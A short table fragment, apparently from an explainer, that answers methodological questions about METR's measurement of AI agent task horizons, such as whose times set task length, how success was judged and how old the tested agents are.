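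| Whose time counts as the length? | Outside baseliners' times, which suit a comparison with a new contractor better than one with experienced staff |
| Do the scores lie within the range that METR rated? | Yes. The chart shows results on rated tasks, with no extrapolation |
| How far did the raters agree, and had they seen the agents' results? | METR has published neither, though sorting tasks into halves is less sensitive to small errors than using exact scores |
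| How old are the agents? | They date from May 2025 or earlier, and horizons have grown many times over since |
| Who or what judged success? | Almost always a program, so a strict human reviewer would probably have accepted even less |
| Is the claim about the level of success or its growth? | The level only. The messier half improved about as fast as the cleaner half |
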